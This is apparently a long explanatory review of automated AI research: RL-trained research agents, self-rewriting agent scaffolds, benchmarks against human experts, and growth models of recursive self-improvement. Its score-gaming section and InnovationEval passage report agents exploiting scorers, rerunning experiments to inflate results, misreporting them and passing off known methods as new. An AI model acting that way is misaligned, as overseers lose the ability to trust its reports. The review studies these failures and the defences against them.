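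The judge is also GPT-5.5. It reads Faraday's work, can rerun the code, and scores five things, including whether the experiment tests what the paper describes and whether Faraday reported its results honestly. Its scores vary from one reading to the next, so the team averages three readings. The judge also estimates how much each turn contributed, and training gives more weight to turns that contributed more.

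Faraday was tested on 68 tasks from scientific fields outside its training. On 60 per cent of them, its average score was higher than those of both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone. Before RL, the same small model with the same coding tool did worst of all the agents tested, so the training taught it to direct the larger model's work. Rewriting GPT-5.5's instructions over 24 rounds hardly narrowed its gap with Faraday.

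It is less clear that Faraday became a better researcher, because the judge that scored the final test had also supplied the reward. Falck and colleagues checked the judge against human experts on tasks where it disagreed with a simpler judge. The rank correlation between the judge and the experts was 0.19, though the correlation between two experts was only slightly higher, at 0.30. Experts also reviewed 41 attempts that the judge had rated far above the competition and preferred Faraday's work in 29, but they have not reviewed a random sample.

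### RL on a single open problem

AlphaEvolve leaves its language model unchanged while it searches. TTT-Discover, the method introduced in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026), instead keeps training the model on the one problem it is meant to solve. It again uses RL as a direct search.

This changes what the reward should encourage. An ordinary policy has to do well on average, but a search needs only one excellent result. TTT-Discover therefore replaces the group-relative advantage with

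A(a) = e^(βR(a)) / E[e^(βR)] − 1

where R(a) is the reward of attempt a, E is the average over attempts, and a larger β favours the best attempts more strongly. (The full version also penalises drift from the starting model.) With β at 20, the leaf program that scored 0.9 gets an advantage of +2.51. The one that scored 0.8 gets −0.52, although it was above average, and the other two get about −1.

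β has to suit the problem. For a problem of Paul Erdős's about how little two sets of numbers can overlap, the reward is 1 divided by the upper bound that a solution proves. TTT-Discover's improvement on the previous record raised that reward by only 0.0003, a difference that a small β would barely register. The program therefore adjusts β as it goes.

The policy can also start from an earlier solution. The program favours those that have led to high scores and gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. A run consists of 50 training steps with 512 attempts each and costs about $500, or two cents an attempt. All the results below come from gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download.

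| Problem | Better if | Best human | Best earlier AI | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's overlap problem | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
| GPU kernel (A100 chip) | Lower | 4,531 μs | None | 2,198 μs |
| GPU kernel (H100 chip) | Lower | 1,371 μs | None | 1,161 μs |
| Programming contest | Higher | 566,997 | 558,026 | 567,062 |
| Cleaning up single-cell data | Higher | 0.64 | None | 0.71 |

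The largest improvement is the kernel for the older A100 chip, which runs about twice as fast as the best human entry. The contest score is barely higher than the human record. The comparison between RL and evolution on these problems is harder to judge. The team gave an open version of AlphaEvolve the same number of attempts, but its prompts grew so long that the model often ran out of room before finishing an answer.

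*CURIO* (2026) applies RL in the same way to seven problems, including Erdős's. Each program has 530 to 1,100 seconds to run and gets a reward of zero if its answer breaks the problem's rules.

### Models that write their own training material

In all these systems, people or other programs supply the practice tasks. SEAL, the method in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), uses RL to teach a model to write its own training data. The model produces a "self-edit", which in practice consists of training examples and settings such as the learning rate. A follow-up paper, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), defines a self-edit as an executable procedure by which a system modifies itself.

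In one experiment, a model with a billion parameters wrote 15 self-edits for each practice task. The program trained a separate copy of the model with each self-edit, then gave each copy a question it had not seen. If a copy answered correctly, the original model learned to write more self-edits like that copy's. After this training, 72.5 per cent of its self-edits for new tasks led to a correct answer, compared with 20 per cent before.

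A second experiment taught a model facts from written passages. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), an overview in Chinese, reports that two rounds of RL raised the model's accuracy from 32.7 to 47.0 per cent. Two rounds are too few to show whether the gains would continue. Scoring each self-edit takes a lot of computation, because the program has to train and test a model every time. Repeated training can also erase what a model already knew.

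Models can also write their own questions. In Absolute Zero, a single model invents programming problems and solves them, while a code interpreter checks that each problem is valid and that the answer is right. R-Zero uses two copies of a model, a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them. The challenger's reward is highest when the solver succeeds about half the time. These questions are also the most useful for training the solver with GRPO, because its attempts are split most evenly between right and wrong answers.

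R-Zero has no outside check on the answers, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. This works only while the solver is usually right. As the questions get harder, more of these answers are wrong, and the solver is trained on its own errors. R-Zero improved a 4-billion-parameter model by 6.5 points on mathematics and 7.5 on general reasoning, but 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports that the answers and the model's performance both got worse after a few rounds. Absolute Zero avoids this problem, but only for questions whose answers a computer can check.

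Neither system changes how the model learns, since people wrote the RL rules for both. SEAL goes a little further by letting the model choose some training settings. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that some systems have become better at producing their next improvements, but only in limited settings. None has shown reliably accelerating self-improvement, and the survey names feedback quality as one of the main obstacles.

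### Score gaming

A model can also earn a high reward without doing the task. In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI published a collection of machine-written GPU kernels. An outside programmer, whom Dai and colleagues cite, re-timed one that was supposedly 150 times faster than the original and found it was three times slower. Sakana had used evolutionary search, so methods other than RL can also exploit a faulty test.

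However, a flaw in the scorer can do wider damage in RL than in search. A search that exploits the flaw produces a bad solution, which people can throw away. In RL, an attempt that exploits it gets the highest advantage in its group, so the model becomes more likely to try the same trick on other tasks.

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang trained an agent that used a simple trick in a Kaggle contest where the task was to pick out the phrase that gives a tweet its mood. The agent stopped using machine learning. Instead, it wrote the contest's scoring formula into its program and searched each tweet for a phrase that scored well.

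Researchers have responded by making the scorer harder to tamper with or fool. Dai's team locked the testing and timing scripts so that the model could not edit them, checked every kernel on five random inputs, and blocked web access and calls to PyTorch's ready-made functions. Zhou's contests keep the test answers hidden, and Faraday has no access to the judge's marking guide. When Yang, He-Yueya and Liang gave partial credit for progress messages such as "loaded data", they had a separate, untrained copy of the model insert the messages, because the agent could otherwise have printed them without doing the work.

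卡皮巴拉在硅谷 argues that hidden tests and private scores work better than instructions not to cheat. Weco, a start-up whose agents rewrite other agents' code, therefore uses a private score to decide which version to keep.

A hidden test still measures only what its designers thought to measure. Falck and colleagues suggest that judging a whole piece of work once it is finished gives a model a less fixed target than a test written in advance. But their judge is a language model with its own weaknesses, and they leave open whether the approach would reduce gaming at a larger scale.

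## How AI agents perform on open research problems

By 2026, researchers were giving language-model agents real problems in AI research, with a fixed budget and often with human experts for comparison. Agents now match or beat experts at some tasks where someone else has defined how the work is scored. They do much worse when they have to invent a new method or decide whether they have answered a question.

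### Autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a simple system called autoresearch in March 2026. A coding agent edits the program that trains a small language model, runs it for exactly five minutes and keeps the edit if the score improves. The score is bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Garry's List explains that this measure doesn't depend on the model's vocabulary size, which makes different designs comparable. The agent runs about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night.

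According to Fortune (2026), Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that together made a larger model train 11 per cent faster. adlrocha's *Auto-research* describes another session, which improved the score by 2.82 per cent in ten and a half hours on one GPU. The largest gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. The agent also found that one group of weights lacked the usual protection against overfitting, although skilled researchers had maintained the code for months.

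The agent was compared with code that people had already tuned, not with a person working for the same two days. The process also isn't recursive, because the agent stays the same and the small model it improves does none of the research. The first 20 discoveries therefore don't make the agent any better at finding the next one. The test on a larger model does show that the changes were useful beyond five-minute runs.

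### Rewriting the research agent

Weco's AIDE², announced in July 2026, is meant to improve the research agent itself. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent running Gemini 3 Flash edits code to raise a score until it has spent a fixed dollar budget. In the outer loop, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 rewrites the inner agent's scaffold without changing either language model.

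The outer loop grades each version a of the inner agent by

g(a) = (1/T) Σₜ rₜ(x̂ₜ)

where T is the number of tasks, x̂ₜ is the solution the agent submits for task t, and rₜ is the score of that solution on private data. The tasks include machine learning contests, programming puzzles and improvements to other agents' prompts and memory. A new version replaces the current one only if it gets a higher grade. All versions have the same budget, so a better grade has to come from spending the money better.

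Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. Seven set a new best grade, together raising it from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, the result of two years of human work, scored 0.749. Two more runs of the same length produced only two and four accepted rewrites.

The rewrites mostly changed how the agent searches and what its prompts contain. The original agent always worked on its best solution so far, and each prompt contained the whole history of the search. The final version chooses among five styles of solution, such as a cautious one and an aggressive one, and every five steps it tries a different style on its best solution. Its prompts contain a short summary instead of the full history, which made them about 7 times shorter on MLE-bench and about 50 times shorter on two other benchmarks. This left more of the budget for new attempts. Some additions had no effect,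 such as a rule meant to stop the agent from choosing solutions that scored well by luck, which never changed a choice in any of the later tests.

Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had not been used to choose the rewrites. One of them, improving a physics-based weather model, was unlike any of the original tasks. The final agent matched or beat the human-built agent on all four, though an earlier version, from step 47, beat the final agent on two. The final agent also gamed its scores less. On a set of GPU kernel tasks, its rate of gaming was 32 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the original agent and 39 per cent for the human-built one.

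Weco's human-built agent wrote all 99 rewrites, so these results don't show that the agent became better at improving agents. In a separate experiment, which the team calls the ignition test, the version from step 47 ran the outer loop instead. It reached an average grade of 0.780 in three runs of 50 steps, while the human-built agent reached 0.782 from the same starting point. The step 47 version got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-built agent, but three runs each are too few to rule out luck, and the team could not afford many more.

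The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets agents rewrite themselves. It tests changes to the code instead of proving that they help, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would. The program keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one to edit its own code, and scores the new version on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench and from 14 to 31 per cent on Polyglot. As a control, Zhang's team repeated the process with the original agent writing every edit, and the scores rose less. This suggests that better agents made better edits, which is more direct evidence of recursive improvement than the ignition test provides.

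The Darwin Gödel Machine selects agents for their coding ability, on the assumption that agents that code well are also good at improving themselves. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's benchmark score was a poor indicator of its potential to improve itself further. A search that always builds on the highest scorer may therefore discard agents that would have had better descendants.

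Wu, Xu, Wen and colleagues, in their survey of recursive self-improvement, treat gains on tasks and better ways of producing updates as separate criteria. There is good evidence that AIDE² has improved on tasks, including unfamiliar ones, but almost none that it has become better at producing updates.

### Competing with human experts

In tests by the independent evaluator METR with models from 2024, agents beat human experts on research engineering tasks when both had two hours, but the humans did better when both had eight. The agents submitted solutions more than ten times as fast as people, but most of these solutions barely improved on the starting code.

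Newer agents can outperform researchers who have a full working day. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, out of another model. Public benchmarks measured each behaviour, and each training run took about half an hour on one GPU. The agents' best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The agents' methods also worked on a benchmark they had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting from human ideas did not help the agents.

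Agents have found it harder to improve code that many people have already optimised. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and its contributors have made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. One of these steps, in November 2024, cut the time from 7.8 to 7.2 minutes by using a pattern of connections from a 2015 image network. METR started six models from the record of March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000. The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each further 1 per cent improvement, and that they spend most of this time on ideas that fail. The estimate is rough because it relies on interviews with two contributors and a language model's guesses. But a test like this has an advantage over published success stories, which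 are a biased sample (METR, 2026).

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether models can choose good experiments, separately from whether they can code. The model being tested designs each experiment and interprets the result, while a fixed coding agent does the rest. The eight tasks include selecting training data and making a model resist malicious prompts. Each attempt is limited to five days and 40 hours of computing on one H100 GPU. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked under the same conditions, and models are compared with the best human attempt at each task.

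The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the compute the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the compute the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final solutions has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

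Jaffe and Sherburn also had a language model check how original the solutions were. It found no components missing from the published literature, either in a sample of 540 model solutions or in the human solutions. About 72 per cent of the human solutions combined known methods, 20 per cent tuned an existing recipe and 8 per cent modified a known component. An expert could do well on these tasks without inventing anything, so they are a poor test of whether a model can invent something.

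### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which the research group Epoch AI directly tested agents' ability to invent. The agents had to find a new way of training language models that matched the gains from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), an RL method they had never seen, which Jonas Hübotter and colleagues published in January 2026.

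SDPO uses information that GRPO throws away. GRPO reduces each attempt to a single number, although a failed program often comes with an error message that explains what went wrong. In SDPO, the model makes an attempt, then rereads it with the feedback added to the prompt and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token. Training moves the model's original probabilities towards these better-informed ones. For an attempt y at task x with feedback f, it reduces

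L(θ) = Σₜ D[π(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), π(· | x, f, y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

where D measures the difference between two probability distributions for the next token. The update treats the second distribution as a fixed target.

In a hypothetical example, a model writes < instead of ≤, so its loop stops one item too early. It had given < a probability of 0.8 and ≤ a probability of 0.1. After reading the error message, it would give them 0.2 and 0.7. SDPO's update shifts the original probabilities towards those values and has little effect on tokens unrelated to the error message. Unlike GRPO, SDPO can single out the faulty token, and it can learn even when every attempt in a group fails.

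Epoch asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to beat a strong existing method, with 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but its method slowed training considerably. When Epoch compared results after similar running times and excluded improvements that broke the task's rules, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Sol seems to have achieved even that by copying methods it already knew. Fable 5's method made no improvement.

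Both agents claimed more than they had achieved. When their ideas failed, they repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best results, so that random variation looked like progress. If the standard deviation between runs is one point, the best of ten identical runs will score about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them. The transcripts show that both agents knew the reruns would inflate their scores, so honest misjudgement can't explain all of the exaggeration. Both also described their methods as if they were new.

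Newer models did not match the SDPO paper's result, even though they had probably seen the paper during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper. Agents therefore had trouble making a known idea work, as well as finding a new one. InnovationEval has covered only one invention so far, so an agent might do better or worse on another.

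### Research questions without a score

InnovationEval still specified what the agents should improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents only a research question. They took the questions from two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but were not yet public, and asked the papers' authors to grade the agents' work. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional credit for GPUs, and web access.

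The agents did all the engineering without help, but the human authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas close to the authors' own, but tested them on small datasets they had hand-picked or made up, and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. The agents asked AI reviewers for comments dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same problems as the human authors, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. GPT-5.6 Sol made similar mistakes when the team repeated one of the tests in OpenAI's scaffold.

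Two papers are a small sample. The graders had also already answered the question in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the work. Blind review avoids that bias, and AI-written papers have passed it, including one by Sakana's AI Scientist at a 2025 workshop. But blind review is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, it found that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that get in.

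Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch also tested six models on tasks from its own research, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. Graders marked the work by hand. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which would be a problem if companies used them to judge each other's research.

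### OpenAI's self-improvement index

OpenAI has an internal index of how well its models do AI research. The tasks include debugging research systems, speeding up kernels, running machine learning experiments and improving another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 per cent, up from 41.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. OpenAI also said Sol carried out the later training of Luna, a smaller model in the same family, from fairly loose instructions.

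The tasks are private, so outsiders can't repeat the test or see how human researchers would score. A single figure also doesn't show which abilities improved. A model that writes much faster kernels could gain as many points as one that designs much better experiments. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page system card for the models doesn't mention Sol's work on Luna.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that none of the three models in the family reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR (2026) likewise concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. METR also tried to estimate the longest task Sol could handle, measured by how long it would take a person. Excluding the attempts in which Sol cheated, METR arrived at 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours, but it does not consider the figure reliable.

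### Why a score makes research easier

An agent can make progress even when most of its ideas fail, provided it can test them quickly and reliably. Karpathy's agent ran 35 experiments for every change that helped, but each failure took only five minutes. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) argues that agents should therefore do well at improving prompts and scaffolds, which are quick to test, and worse at pre-training, where it is expensive to find out whether a change works at full scale.

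Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much the score helps by hiding it in four of their tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057, though with only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. Without the score, both models made their own tests, but Opus 4.5 usually took the test examples from its own training data, and the results often predicted its real score poorly. The human experts could see the score, so the lower multipliers understate how well the models would compare with people who couldn't.

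An agent can't tell from a score alone whether a small gain is real. The best human experts in TasteVal began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. People usually changed one thing at a time, but Fable 5.1 tended to put several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom dropped an idea partway through.

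Training probably widens the gap, because RL gives models the most practice on work that a computer can score. The same pattern appears in political science, where Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions. They also note that AI is quickly solving hard open problems in mathematics. Such proofs can require new ideas, so a lack of creativity is unlikely to fully explain the gap. In mathematics, someone has usually posed the question already, and a computer can check the proof.

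### Whether the gap will close

Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that AI companies may not yet be training models specifically to choose good experiments. If so, the rapid gains in TasteVal are a by-product of general progress, and direct training could add to them. Falck's team has already trained Faraday using a language model's judgement of whole research projects, so companies don't need an exact score to start such training.

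Better scaffolds might also help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it started to write down predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early, and it read more widely, all habits that could have helped Kirgis's agents. Its multiplier was 1.38 times as high, at 53 per cent higher cost, though the confidence interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is also consistent with no improvement.

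There are also reasons to expect the gap to last. Progress on TasteVal has come mainly from tuning and adapting known methods, and it may slow once further gains depend on new ones. Models are also improving only slowly at judging ideas before testing them. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier runs. The best models are about halfway from the accuracy of repeating the last score to the highest accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will be 90 per cent of the way there by October 2030.

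## When automated research would accelerate itself

Better AI can do more research, but each discovery uses up some of the easier ideas. Whether progress keeps speeding up depends on which effect is stronger. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used a standard model of economic growth to reduce the question to a single number, the strength of the feedback loop. When this number is above 1, AI progress accelerates even if human labour and computing power stay the same. They roughly estimate that it is below 1 but rising.

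### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones published the underlying model in 1995. In it, the rate at which researchers find new ideas depends on how much effort they put in and how many ideas they have already found. For AI, the stock of ideas is algorithmic efficiency, A, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text by a factor of 700, so A rose 700-fold on that measure.

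Research effort, R, combines the work of human researchers, the work of AI researchers and the computing power spent on experiments. If Ȧ is the rate at which A improves, the model is

Ȧ = R^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ measures how much faster ideas arrive when effort rises, and β measures how quickly they get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, R^λ / A^β. If β is 0.5 and effort stays the same, a fourfold rise in efficiency halves the growth rate. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that ideas had become harder to find in industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress took ever more research.

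AI differs from farming because better algorithms produce more capable AI, which adds to research effort. Let C be the capability of AI systems. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in C raises R by k per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in A raises C by c per cent. (Economists call k and c elasticities.) With human labour and compute held fixed, R then grows in proportion to A^(kc), and the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to

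A^(λkc − β)

This increases with A only if λkc is greater than β. Dividing by β gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

s = (λ/β) × k × c > 1

Here s is the strength of the loop. The first term, λ/β, is the return to research, or how much efficiency eventually grows for each 1 per cent of growth in effort. The second is how strongly research effort responds to capability, and the third is how strongly capability responds to efficiency. Because the terms multiply, a low value for any one of them weakens the whole loop.

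When s is below 1, growth fades unless outside inputs keep rising. Growth is steady when s is exactly 1 and speeds up when s is above 1. If s stayed above 1, capability would become infinite in a finite time, which is how Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion. No physical system can do that, so s has to fall eventually, and the practical effect depends on how much progress happens first.

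### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research from past growth. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, R^λ and A^β must grow equally fast, so λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers at leading companies and the supply of AI chips have each grown roughly threefold a year, so the ratio is about 1.

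Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Ten times as much training compute has typically raised a model's score by about 15 points. They define C as e raised to the power of the index, which gives a c of about 6.5, assuming that better algorithms raise the score just as more compute does.

The condition then requires k to be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than that.

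The figure is probably lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which gives a loop strength of 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or roughly 0.6.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It comes from the engineers' own impressions and covers only their work, while research also depends on experiments. If the true gain were twofold, each point would be worth about 4 per cent and the loop strength would be about 0.3.

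The estimate could also be too low, because the 9 per cent is an average over all 16 points and the latest points have probably added more than the first ones. The return to research is uncertain too. The threefold growth in efficiency comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, but a newer estimate for the whole process of building a model is tenfold a year. With the tenfold figure and the same growth in effort, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the estimated 9. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

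### Faster growth below the threshold

A loop strength of 0.6 would still matter a great deal. Suppose that hiring and new computing power would raise algorithmic efficiency by 10 per cent a year without any help from AI. The resulting better AI adds another 6 points of growth, which in turn add 3.6, then 2.2, and so on. The total approaches 25 per cent a year. In general, feedback multiplies long-run growth by

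1 / (1 − s)

which is 2.5 when s is 0.6 and 10 when s is 0.9. This holds only while the elasticities stay constant and outside inputs keep growing exponentially. If companies stopped adding people and chips, growth would fade, though more slowly than it would without the loop.

*Speed-up calculator* uses the same multiplier to estimate how much full automation would speed up AI progress without a runaway. It also accounts for faster growth in the research workforce, because a company can add AI researchers as quickly as it adds computing power. Davidson's quick best guess is that algorithms and other software would improve 3.3 times as fast. If software accounts for half of AI progress and growing compute for the rest, overall progress would be about 2.1 times as fast.

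Mikhail Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* adds time to the model. An improvement has to pass through evaluation, training and deployment before it helps anyone do research, and some of the benefit gets lost on the way. Burtsev calculates a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic:

R_AI = χa / σ

Here a is how much a small gain in capability could raise later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives the development process, and σ is how much harder further progress becomes. If a gain could raise productivity by 30 per cent, but only half of that benefit survives and further progress becomes 20 per cent harder, then R_AI is (0.5 × 0.30)/0.20, or 0.75. Each gain then produces a smaller one, and the effect dies out. Doubling the surviving fraction would raise R_AI to 1.5.

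Even then, the length of the development cycle limits the pace. With an R_AI of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a lead over the previous trend can at best double about every ten months, however much a company spends. Spending more speeds up progress but, in Burtsev's basic model, doesn't change R_AI. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that AI has crossed the threshold, and a process that has just crossed it may look like ordinary growth for a while.

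Several companies can also cross the threshold together when none would alone. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from the other's, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. The combined number is 1.1. An estimate based on a single company, like the one from Anthropic's engineers, could leave out the gains that come from other companies.

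### Labour and experimental compute

AI researchers are useful only if they have enough computing power to test their ideas. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, approximates the combined effect with the formula

R = L^0.55 × E^0.45

where L is labour, human or AI, and E is experimental compute. Quadrupling both quadruples research effort. Quadrupling labour alone multiplies it by 4^0.55, or about 2.1. To get a tenfold increase from labour alone, a company would need about 66 times as much of it.

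AI progress as a whole speeds up even less. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt guessed that in early April AI tools were making engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as productive, but speeding up AI progress by only 15 to 20 per cent. The overall effect is smaller because engineering is only one part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of progress.

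Greenblatt's formula has no upper limit, because enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. In other models it can't. Economists often use

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other, and both inputs start at 1. As ρ approaches 0, this becomes a formula like Greenblatt's with equal exponents. When ρ is negative, research effort has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson works out the ceiling for several values of ρ. They appear in the last column here, and the other two columns follow from the same formula.

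| ρ | 4 times the labour | 50 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 7.1 | No limit |
| −0.2 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 6 |
| −0.5 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2 |

Estimates from other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, and Epoch AI has used −0.4. At that value, research with today's compute could never go more than six times as fast as it does now. But the rows differ little when labour only quadruples, so the modest speed-ups companies have seen so far are weak evidence of where the ceiling is.

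Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure directly how readily labour and compute can replace each other in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model suggests that they can do so readily, but a second version that accounts for the growing size of frontier models suggests that they can't. The results conflict because nobody knows whether a useful experiment has to grow with the largest models. If tests on small models are good enough, the same chips can run more of them as algorithms improve, but if tests have to be close to full size, each experiment needs more compute with every new generation of models.

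Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could settle the question by giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Davidson expects labour to replace compute more easily in AI research than in most industries. A laboratory short of compute can use extra labour to choose its experiments more carefully, run them at a smaller scale and stop the bad ones early. Claude Opus 5.5 used compute sparingly on TasteVal, which provides some support for this, though only for tasks of up to five days.

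In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company with the same total compute as a current laboratory but far fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress than the laboratory should also expect a company with a huge number of fast automated researchers to make much more.

The comparison shows that labour matters today, but adding labour may not speed up research as much as removing it slows research down. With ρ at −0.4, cutting labour to a fiftieth makes research 14 times slower, while multiplying it by 50 makes research only 3.5 times faster. Someone who believes in a compute bottleneck can therefore agree that the slow company would do terribly.

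### Growth spurts

A loop can be above the threshold for a while and then fall below it. One reason is that AI may speed up some parts of model training and not others. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' examples, training consists of two necessary processes whose computing costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

AI can improve the second process but not the first. If A₁ and A₂ both start at 2, overall efficiency is 1, and each process takes half the compute. When AI makes the second process ten times as efficient, overall efficiency rises to 1.8. Another tenfold improvement raises it only to 1.98, and progress on the second process alone can never raise it past 2. The resulting growth spurt ends unless AI also learns to improve the first process.

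Some components also have little room for improvement. A GPU kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. If AI helps most where results are easy to check, as Cunningham and colleagues expect, its largest early gains may come in the areas with the least room for improvement.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a small example. METR estimated that people become more cost-effective than agents at speeding up the training code at a budget somewhere between zero and $3,000. Agents found low-cost improvements at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending, while people kept finding more.

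This is evidence of diminishing returns to spending more on the same agent. It is weaker evidence about better agents, which the core loop depends on, because a better agent might find improvements that the old one couldn't, however much was spent on it. Extra spending on existing agents matters for a second loop, in which more efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. METR's result suggests that this second loop is currently weak.

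### Narrow and broad capability

The model treats capability as one quantity, but the skills needed for AI research may improve without much change in other skills. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, which helps to find better algorithms and so feeds back into research, from broad capability, which determines what AI can do in the rest of the economy and isn't required for the feedback loop.

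The condition for algorithms to accelerate stays the same, with narrow capability in place of C. For broad capability, it also matters whether better algorithms keep helping as much as before. Suppose the response of broad capability to efficiency changes by δ per cent for each 1 per cent rise in A. The growth rate of broad capability is then proportional to

A^(λkc − β + δ)

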